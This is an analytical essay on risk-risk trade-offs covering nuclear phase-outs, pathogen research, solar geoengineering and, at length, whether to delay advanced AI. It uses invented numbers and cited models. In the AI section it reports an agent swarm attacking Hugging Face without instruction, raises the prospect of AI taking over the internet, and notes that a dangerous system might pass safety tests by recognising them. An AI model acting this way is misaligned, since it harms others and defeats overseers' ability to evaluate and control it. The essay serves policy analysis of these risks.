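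The right comparison needs an accident rate, and the result depends heavily on which record the rate comes from. At the world's rate of one accident per 8,500 reactor-years, Japan's roughly 50 usable reactors would have one every 170 years, and it would have to kill about 190,000 people to justify 1,100 deaths a year from cold. At Japan's own rate of one accident in roughly 1,500 reactor-years, they would have one every 30 years, and the break-even toll falls to about 33,000. Japan has more earthquakes and tsunamis than most countries with reactors, which is a reason to use its own record, but one accident is a very small sample.

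Fukushima killed far fewer than 33,000 people, but it could have been worse. In late March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, outlined a worst case for the government in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The actual evacuation killed roughly 0.8 per cent of the 150,000 or so people who left their homes. If 30 million people had to leave and the same share died, the toll would be nearly 250,000. This estimate is crude, since many of those who died were frail patients whom a better-planned evacuation might have saved. But at Japan's own accident rate, the halt would save lives if about one accident in seven killed that many people.

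Fukushima is thought to have caused 1,362 deaths, and in the worst scenario sketched it might have caused 250,000. Neither figure is a good estimate for the next accident, because a single outcome, whether the actual one or the worst one, may not be typical. An analyst needs the range between them and the probability of each part of it, which can't be derived from the Japanese record.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

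In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned an assessment of their risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, completed it in 2016. Its analysts had little evidence on how often laboratory workers make serious mistakes, so they mostly compared work on modified strains with work on existing ones. They examined whether an accident with a modified strain would be more likely to start an outbreak, or would start a worse one.

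Estimating the ratio of the two strains' risks requires less of the missing data. For example, the rate of human error cancels out if it is the same for both strains. But a government also needs to know the absolute risk to decide whether to allow the work. Suppose an outbreak would kill a million people and a modified strain is five times as likely as the existing one to cause it. If the existing strain has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak each year, the modification adds 4 expected deaths a year. If that chance is one in a thousand, it adds 4,000.

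The benefits were even harder to quantify. Knowing more about a virus saves lives only if it leads to a better vaccine or an earlier warning, and if health officials then act on it. Gryphon's analysts therefore described the possible benefits in words and looked at whether safer methods could provide them. They were right to check this, because only the benefit beyond what safer methods provide counts in favour of the riskier experiment. But they had expressed the risks as ratios and the benefits in words, so they could not calculate a net figure.

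Officials used it to decide which research needed closer review. A federal advisory board drew on it in May 2016 when it recommended extra scrutiny for a small group of experiments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review proposals one at a time, considering among other things whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025, just before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. They missed the September deadline. In more than ten years, American policy has gone from a pause to case-by-case review and back to a pause, and it has never been based on a calculated net risk.

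### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Both using it and refusing it could have very bad results, so researchers have applied risk-risk analysis to it. *Solar Radiation Modification: A Risk-Risk Analysis* (Felgenhauer, Wiener and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework for comparing a warmer world without geoengineering to a cooler one with its side effects.

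Harding and colleagues (2024) quantified part of the comparison in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*. They combined two climate models with evidence on how death rates change with temperature. They estimated that in a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, 1°C of cooling would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year from heat and cold, about 13 times the number they expected the particles to cause through air pollution and damage to the ozone layer.

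The expected result is many fewer deaths, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 2.7 million fewer a year to 1.2 million more. Harding and colleagues put the chance that the benefit exceeds the direct harm at 61 per cent. Deaths would fall mainly in hot, poor countries and rise in some cool, rich ones, where cold kills more people than heat.

That calculation leaves out several of the most serious dangers. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would return over a decade or so, much faster than people, crops and wildlife could adapt. Parker and Irvine argued in *Earth's Future* in 2018 that spare equipment in several countries could make this unlikely, because operators would have some months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. Spare equipment would help more after a technical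 failure or an attack on one site than after a catastrophe that stopped every country from spraying at once.

Governments might also cut emissions less because geoengineering makes warming feel less urgent, a lulling effect on the scale of whole countries. This would reduce the benefit of geoengineering and make a sudden stop more dangerous, since it would be masking more warming. The size of the effect is unknown, and surveys of what people say they would do are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

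Other effects are hard to model. Changes in rainfall could damage harvests in one region and help them in another, and countries could fight over who sets the temperature. In 2022 Biermann and colleagues called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, arguing that its risks are poorly understood and that no existing institution could control it fairly.

A break-even value gives some idea of how much these omissions matter. Harding and colleagues' central figures imply a net saving of about 370,000 lives a year. If geoengineering had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to kill 37 million people to cancel the saving. At 0.1 per cent, it would have to kill 370 million. Those numbers are enormous, but so is the disruption critics have in mind. Uncontrolled warming also has dangerous extremes that the 400,000 does not include.

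### Precaution when every option is dangerous

Many people turn to the *precautionary principle* when faced with a possible catastrophe. Its weak form is that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) doesn't object to the weak form, but he does object to a strong form, under which regulation is required whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative, and people who want to go ahead must prove that their activity is safe. He finds the strong form in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, which says that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

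He argues that the strong form rules out every option, including doing nothing. It forbids nuclear power because a reactor might melt down. But a country without nuclear power is likely to burn more fossil fuel, which kills people and warms the climate, so the principle also forbids a ban. It even forbids a cautious rule on arsenic in drinking water. A stricter American limit would have cost over $200 million a year, and by the lowest cut-offs in health-health analysis, that expense could itself cause as many as 30 deaths. Those cut-offs are probably too low, but the strong principle counts speculative harms, so its supporters can't dismiss these deaths as speculative.

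People still feel that the precautionary principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this is because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they tend to see nature as safe and new technology as dangerous. They also worry more about disasters that come easily to mind, whatever their probability. After Fukushima, Germans had seen film of reactor buildings exploding, but no film could show that slightly dirtier power had caused a particular death.

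These habits explain part of the support for closing reactors, but the supporters weren't necessarily wrong. The costs and benefits of closure are closer when measured in money than in deaths, and a person can reasonably care about losing a region as well as losing lives.

Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, draws a different conclusion from the same problem. In *Geoengineering: Symmetric precaution* (2021), published in *Science*, he calls for equal caution about the risks of developing geoengineering and of not having it. Critics often want to restrict research because it might lead to reckless use. Parson replies that if climate change turns out worse than expected, governments may need geoengineering quickly, and without research they would have to use it in ignorance or not at all.

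This rule is fair to both sides, but it doesn't establish which is right. It is useful in practice because it favours steps that lower both risks. A small research programme under public control may be one such step, because it could reveal a fatal flaw as well as a workable method. Opponents doubt that it would lower both risks, because they expect research to create experts and companies with an interest in going further. Parson's principle gives no reason to dismiss this claim about how institutions behave.

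### How much extra weight to give a catastrophe

Many people think, with good reason, that a disaster that kills a million people at once is worse than a million separate deaths. Survivors of ordinary accidents still have hospitals, harvests and a working government, but a large enough catastrophe destroys what survivors depend on, causing more deaths later. If it killed everyone, it would also prevent all future generations. An irreversible mistake also takes away the chance to use anything people learn afterwards. In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein himself defended extra precaution against these kinds of harm, as long as regulators also consider the cost and dangers of the precautions.

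In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stricter rule for some cases. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of, and the other options could have results that nobody should accept. This rule avoids the paralysis Sunstein described because it gives a clear answer when one option is safe and the rest are not.

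Choosing between risks is harder when no option is safe. Suppose that going ahead with a technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, while stopping it would cause 12,000 ordinary deaths and might also carry a chance of an equally large catastrophe. The table shows how the expected totals change if the analyst counts each death in a catastrophe once, twice or 20 times.

| Option | Counted once | Counted twice | Counted 20 times |
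|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Stop, with no chance of catastrophe | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Stop, with a 0.9 per cent chance | 21,000 | 30,000 | 192,000 |
| Stop, with a 1.1 per cent chance | 23,000 | 34,000 | 232,000 |

If only one option can end in catastrophe, giving extra weight to catastrophic deaths favours the other, as supporters of the weighting intend. Counting those deaths twice is enough to make stopping the better choice. If both options can end in catastrophe, a modest weight makes little difference. A large weight makes ordinary deaths negligible and, because it applies to both options, cancels out. The choice then depends on whether the chance of catastrophe after stopping is 0.9 or 1.1 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a chance that closely.

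Anyone who gives extra weight to catastrophe therefore has to show that only one of the options risks it, or that one is much more likely to cause it. This is fairly easy for reactors, since no single coal plant can destroy a region, although many of them together may push the climate towards disaster. It is much harder for geoengineering. A decision to delay advanced AI also depends on this comparison if rivals, wars or pandemics could cause a catastrophe during the delay.

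### When the average depends on the rarest case

Expected deaths work well for cars and medicines because most of the total comes from events that researchers can count. With catastrophes, most of it can come from the event they know least about. Suppose an activity carries these yearly risks:

- a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths
- a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths
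- a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths

The total is 1,110, and 90 per cent of it comes from the last line. If the true chance on that line is one in a million, the total falls to 210. If it is one in 10,000, the total rises to 10,110. Better data on the first two lines would hardly change the total, but those are the only lines anyone is likely to get data on. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme case of this problem. He showed that if the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, the expected loss can grow without bound, so the result depends on where the analyst cuts off the range.

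A long run without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under the statistical *rule of three*, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. By 2017 Germany had about 800 reactor-years without a major accident. That record alone is not enough to rule out a rate of one per 270 reactor-years, which is higher than the break-even rate in the first row of the German table. Only the world's record, which mixes designs and countries, makes such a rate look implausible, and a technology that is new everywhere has no such record.

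A regulator who approves 1,000 products, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people, should expect about 10,000 deaths and will probably see between 4,000 and 16,000. If 50,000 people die, the regulator knows that the estimates were wrong. A single decision with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people has the same expected number of deaths, but the result is either no deaths or a million. If nobody dies, the regulator learns little about whether the estimate was right, because even a decision with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would cause no deaths nine times out of ten.

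Expected deaths still matter for a decision that happens only once, though some people conclude otherwise. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths is worse than a 0.1 per cent chance, whether or not anyone repeats the choice. But a single decision leaves no later chance to correct an error in the estimate, so the error directly affects the result.

Wiener favours rules that regulators plan to revise as evidence comes in, and he thinks this can work even for regional disasters. He makes an exception for the most extreme risks, which are too rare to learn from, too large to arouse the sympathy people feel for a single victim, and too destructive for anyone to wait and see. Regulators can still study near misses, as Kondo did in his Fukushima sketch, but someone has to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

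A regulator's ability to withdraw also changes with time. A government could stop a small geoengineering programme in its first years with little harm, because the programme would be holding back little warming. After fifty years, stopping could itself cause a catastrophe. A staged start is therefore useful only if the dangerous effects appear while it is still safe to stop, and the analyst must check this separately for each danger. Air pollution from the particles might show up early, but a slow decline in governments' efforts to cut emissions might not.

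For decisions like these, an analyst should report the steady death toll and the chance of catastrophe separately, with a range for each. The decision-maker can then see how much of the answer comes from counted deaths and how much from an assumed probability.

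## Running the test on a decision to delay advanced AI

Supporters of a delay in building much more capable AI expect it to make a disaster caused by AI less likely, while opponents expect it to make other disasters more likely. Neither side can estimate these risks by counting past cases. Suppose the leading developers could delay for one year, two years, or not at all.

### Who decides, and compared with what

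A company can delay its own work without asking anyone, but a joint delay is harder. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

The baseline is a world in which developers build AI on their present schedule. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) stresses that declining to build it isn't safe either. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is in no danger. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them eventually, and waiting for a better surgeon has its own risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and wars and engineered diseases could kill many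 more.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) describes the same choice as a trade-off between two kinds of risk. A *state risk* lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable position, so it adds up over time. A *transition risk* comes from the step that takes them out of that position. Waiting adds to the state risk but may let people make the transition safer.

### What a delay might lower and raise

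The target risk is a catastrophe caused by AI. Amodei thinks this risk has become more urgent for two reasons. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so their abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further, and Bostrom describes them as regarding disaster as almost certain and wanting a worldwide ban.

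A delay lowers this risk only if someone uses the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks they can learn a lot from current models, and that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much.

The ancillary benefits of delay include less misuse, since criminals would have to wait longer for more powerful cyberattack tools, and more time for public debate and new institutions. The target risk already includes misuse that kills millions, so an analyst should count only the reduction in smaller harms here.

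Opponents point to several countervailing risks:

- **Other catastrophes.** Safe, very capable AI might help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and a delay postpones that help.
- **A less careful leader.** Work could move to a competitor or a country that takes fewer precautions.
- **A pause that never ends.** A temporary ban could become permanent, or require a control apparatus that makes governments more authoritarian.
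- **A sudden jump.** If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once it ends.

All four appear in Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the second point about AI rules in general, arguing that they often push harm towards places with less oversight because companies adapt to them. His argument is conceptual and has no data, so it justifies including the effect but doesn't help estimate its size.

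The third danger depends on how long the pause lasts. Critics of an indefinite pause argue that nobody can prove a new system safe, so governments would keep extending a ban. Germany's closure of its reactors began in 2011 as a three-month moratorium. But biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments within about a year, so extension isn't inevitable. The need for heavy surveillance also grows with time, because smaller groups can afford to train dangerous systems as chips and methods improve. That need is a much stronger objection to a thirty-year ban than to a two-year delay.

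### An invented calculation

The numbers below are invented and only show how the effects combine.

- AI built now has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each year of delay lowers that chance by a twentieth of its value.
- Other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, until safe AI puts an end to them.
- A delay of either length has a 20 per cent chance of handing the lead to a developer whose AI is 2 percentage points riskier.

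After one year, the AI risk has fallen from 10 to 9.5 per cent. The year of waiting adds 0.09 points of other risk rather than 0.1, because a war during the delay changes the outcome only if AI would have gone well afterwards. The less careful developer adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The changes in total risk, in percentage points, are:

one year: −0.5 + 0.09 + 0.4 = −0.01

two years: −0.98 + 0.18 + 0.4 = −0.4

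A two-year delay therefore passes the net-risk test, because it cuts the total risk from 10 to about 9.6 per cent. A one-year delay makes almost no difference, because it carries the same risk of losing the lead as a two-year delay but allows only half the safety work.

The third assumption makes the longer delay look better than it should, since rivals have more time to catch up in two years than in one. If each year has a separate 20 per cent chance of losing the lead, the chance over two years is 36 per cent, and the gain from a two-year delay shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.07.

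### Which inputs decide the sign

The table gives the break-even value of each input, with the others held fixed.

| Input | Assumed | Break-even, one year | Break-even, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk without a delay | 10% | 9.8% | 6% |
| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% of its value | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Other catastrophes, per year | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| Chance of losing the lead | 20% | 20.5% | 40% |
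| Extra risk from the new leader | 2 points | 2.05 points | 4 points |

Nobody can tell a 20 per cent chance from a 20.5 per cent one, so the one-year result gives no reason for or against delay. The two-year result has more room for error, but not much. If safety work goes half as fast, the delay raises total risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of losing the lead doubles, the gain disappears. Doubling the yearly chance of other catastrophes only cuts the gain from 0.4 to 0.2 points. On these numbers, the claim that AI would protect people from other catastrophes matters less than the pace of safety research or the conduct of rivals.

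The pace of research could change the answer most. If a two-year delay halved the AI risk, which is one reading of Amodei's phrase "greatly reduce", total risk would fall by about 4.4 points. The delay would then pass the test even if the less careful developer were certain to take the lead.

The chance of losing the lead depends on who delays. Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months, so a company that stops alone for a year will probably lose it. If all American companies stop together, the likely rival is China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect that lead by limiting exports of advanced chips and strengthening measures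 against model theft. Anyone who objects that a slowdown sacrifices national security has to argue that the lead would disappear during the delay despite such measures.

A delay that every serious developer joined and others could verify would remove the 0.4 points, so total risk would fall by about 0.4 points over one year and 0.8 over two. Governments have shown little interest in such a delay so far. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

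### Why published models disagree

Binder's model assumes that the decision-maker has no rivals. The best policy is to keep waiting while each extra year raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the annual background chance of extinction. With the invented inputs, the first year of delay raises the chance that AI goes well from 90 to 90.5 per cent, a proportional increase of about 0.56 per cent, while the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 32 years, until the AI risk is below 2 per cent.

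Bostrom's model counts the expected remaining years of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and ends ageing. Building it immediately then increases their expected remaining years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33 per cent.

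Those figures compare building it now with never building it. For the length of a delay, his formula is

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the AI risk at the start, *r* is the yearly rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. With the invented inputs, *p* is 0.10 and *r* is 0.051. His death rates are 0.025 (1 ÷ 40) and 0.0007 (1 ÷ 1,400). The expression in square brackets is then 0.31. Any value below 1 means that the best delay is zero. A delay would help only if the AI risk started above 32 per cent or fell by about 20 per cent a year.

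Binder's model supports a delay of 32 years and Bostrom's supports none because they include different losses from waiting. In Binder's model, each year of delay carries a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity dies out. In Bostrom's, each living person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying of ordinary causes during the year and missing a very long life.

An annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the next few years. It gives the right average lifespan only if people are equally likely to die every year, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, some delay would be worthwhile if the AI risk started above about 12 per cent or fell by about 6 per cent a year. The invented inputs, a 10 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent a year, still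 fall slightly short, whereas the original formula made the case against delay look overwhelming.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis. He notes that from their standpoint, even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. In the introduction to a forum version of the paper, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse that standpoint too but set the work aside.

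Ordinary deaths should be counted separately from the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, the two-year delay prevents an expected 32 million deaths. About 124 million people will die of ordinary causes in those two years. If AI that went well would have prevented more than about 29 per cent of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. That would require very fast medical progress, because new treatments usually need trials and then take time to reach everyone.

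In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction to ask when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. His answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. As a simplified example, suppose AI would multiply everyone's income but might first kill everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year.

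| How income affects well-being | Highest acceptable risk, income × 10 | Highest acceptable risk, income × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 28% | 43% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% |

The first row uses log utility, as did the first model Jones presented in a lecture, according to Markus' Academy (2023). In the second row, people who are already ten times richer gain so little from further growth that they would accept almost no extra risk for it. Bostrom reports that, in Jones's work, people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. A net-risk test would count those prevented deaths but not the growth, so Jones's results can't simply replace the calculation above.

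In a follow-up post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to work on safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind one table, and that a pause was the best option in some cases once the error was corrected. Few people can check such a model by reading it, so someone should rerun the code before a government relies on the result.

Models of this kind also assume a single decision-maker who wants what is best for everyone. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival would accept a larger AI risk than is best for humanity. Suppose safety research lowers the AI risk by 10 per cent a year. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, it is best for humanity to wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent. A government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would go ahead at about 9 per cent. Binder warns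 that spreading a safety technique could therefore backfire if it makes AI safe enough for such a government to go ahead but not safe enough for humanity. This resembles the lulling effect, but the cause is a rational choice. With these numbers, though, a technique that cut the AI risk from 12 to 6 per cent would still help, because the government would go ahead at once at 6 per cent instead of about three years later at 9. The technique would increase the danger only if those three years would have brought something better, such as a more careful developer getting there first.

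### Checking for the mistakes regulators have made

The calculation favors delay by assuming that if a rival takes the lead, its AI still arrives a year or two late. But a rival that didn't stop might build it on the original date. In those cases, the world faces the 2 additional points of risk but gets no extra year of safety work and no extra year of other dangers. With every number in the list of assumptions unchanged, the one-year result then moves from −0.01 to +0.07, which reverses the verdict, and the two-year gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

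Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, but mentions only two side benefits: more money for safety research and more serious preparation. The list isn't his whole case, because he includes safety progress elsewhere in his models, but anyone who quotes the list alone would fail the parity check.

The calculation also leaves out the ancillary benefits and the chance that a pause becomes permanent. A permanent pause is hard to classify. It would remove the 10 per cent AI risk, and other catastrophes, at 0.1 per cent a year, would take about 105 years to add up to the same total. Over one century it would therefore slightly lower the chance of catastrophe, but it would also give up any good AI might have done. If an analyst counts a permanent ban or a lasting dictatorship as a catastrophe in itself, however, a 0.4 per cent chance that the two-year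 delay causes one would cancel the delay's gain.

Both figures for the less careful developer are guesses about what companies and governments would do. As with the fuel-economy forecasts, people could pick the guess that suits the policy they already favour. Publishing a range of results would show that a one-year delay lowers the overall risk of catastrophe under some plausible guesses and raises it under others.

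Amodei has a stake in the decision, because his company would be subject to any slowdown and competes with the companies he wants to slow. The Indian Express notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when his September essay appeared, and Alberto mentions that some people read the essay as marketing. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That makes pacing easier for companies to accept, but a company near the front would also want such an arrangement.

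Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted it to slow down. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts the second claim more than he argues for it, and has to believe it to justify his company's strategy. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current safety practice falls far short, but he agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

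Amodei could be right despite his financial interest, and people without shares in an AI company can be attached to their conclusions too. But a developer shouldn't be the only source of the test's inputs. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check how well safeguards work and whether a delay is producing any safety progress, though they would know less about what a foreign rival would do.

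The calculation uses an average AI risk and an average rate of progress, which can mislead if the two are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to make safe. In the easy case, the risk is 2 per cent and falls by 9 per cent of its value a year. In the hard case, it is 18 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its value a year. The averages are still 10 and 5 per cent, but a two-year delay now raises total risk by 0.2 percentage points, because safety work makes little progress when the risk is high. If the two rates are swapped, so that the larger risk falls faster, the same delay lowers total risk by about 1 percentage point.

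This fault is easy to miss because it would not change any of the averages in the published table of assumptions. It also weakens a common argument for delay, since evidence that AI is very dangerous supports a delay only if researchers can reduce the danger in the time available.

### Which methods carry over

Some of the methods used in food, drug and pollution rules work just as well for a decision to delay advanced AI. Others depend on having records of past cases or being able to correct mistakes afterward, which isn't possible with a catastrophe.

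| Method | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the risks lowered from the risks raised | Whole | The logic doesn't depend on how rare an event is, although the total is only as good as its inputs |
| Forecasting a baseline and comparing several options | Whole | It is harder because each developer's choice affects what the others do, but no less necessary |
| Searching equally hard for harms and benefits | Whole | Both sides of the debate publish lists that favour them |
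| Break-even values | Whole | They show which guesses matter without requiring anyone to know the true value |
| Looking for options that lower both risks | Whole | An option that lowers both needs no exact estimate of either |
| Statutes that set the test | In part | A legislature could copy a duty to consider net risk, but it would have to define a catastrophe and decide who must prove what |
| Forecasting how people respond | In part | The break-even calculation works, but a few companies and governments are less predictable than millions of drivers |
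| Balancing the two errors in drug approval | In part | A wrongful delay counts as an error here too, but no trial can measure how often a test misses a catastrophic AI |
| Staged release and withdrawal | In part | They help with harms that appear early and can be undone, and not with a system that people can no longer control |
| Common units and weights | In part | Two disasters that would kill everyone can be subtracted directly, but nobody agrees how to weigh one against a dictatorship |
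| Accident rates from past records | Not at all | There is no record of catastrophes caused by AI |
| Deaths caused by lost income | Not at all | They belong with ordinary deaths and say nothing about the chance of a catastrophe |
| Compensation for those who lose | Not at all | Nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards |

Reporting effects by group also carries over in part. AI that kills everyone would harm every group, but waiting doesn't harm every group. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old can accept a delay of several years much more easily than someone of 80, and an average over the whole population hides that conflict.

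### Options that lower both risks

The calculation so far assumes that developers delay either every advanced system or none. They could instead pause only when a system fails a safety test. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, with an 82 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other nine each have a 2 per cent chance, so the average is still 10 per cent. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The other invented numbers stay the same.

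| Rule | Change in total risk, one-year delay | Change in total risk, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every system | −0.01 points | −0.4 points |
| Delay only systems that fail the test | −0.3 points | −0.6 points |

The conditional rule does better although it delays only 17 per cent of systems. Delaying a system that passed the test raises total risk on average, because little danger is left to remove and the developer could still lose its lead.

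The result depends on a good test. For a two-year delay, the test has to catch at least 57 per cent of dangerous systems, or delaying every system would be better. A dangerous system might pass by recognising the test and behaving well during it. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, and that regulators may find it hard to define a precise passing standard.

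The timing of a pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a very capable system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. If AI risk fell by 30 per cent of its value in that first year instead of 5 per cent, a one-year delay would lower total risk by about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.01. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards such a system and then take care over releasing it. Moving quickly is risky, because if the burst of progress doesn't come, developers will have reached the dangerous stage sooner for no benefit.

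A leading developer can also use its lead to pause for safety work. If it is three months ahead and pauses for three months, no rival overtakes it. Even at the ordinary rate of progress, total risk falls by about 0.1 points, more than with the one-year delay. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. That automatic end also means the pause can't last long when the leading developers are close together.

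A joint delay could last longer. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. The fixed period makes a permanent ban less likely, and the inspections make cheating less likely. In the invented calculation, a joint two-year delay beats a unilateral one by about 0.4 points whether the AI risk starts at 5 or 20 per cent. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that any delay should include rivals.
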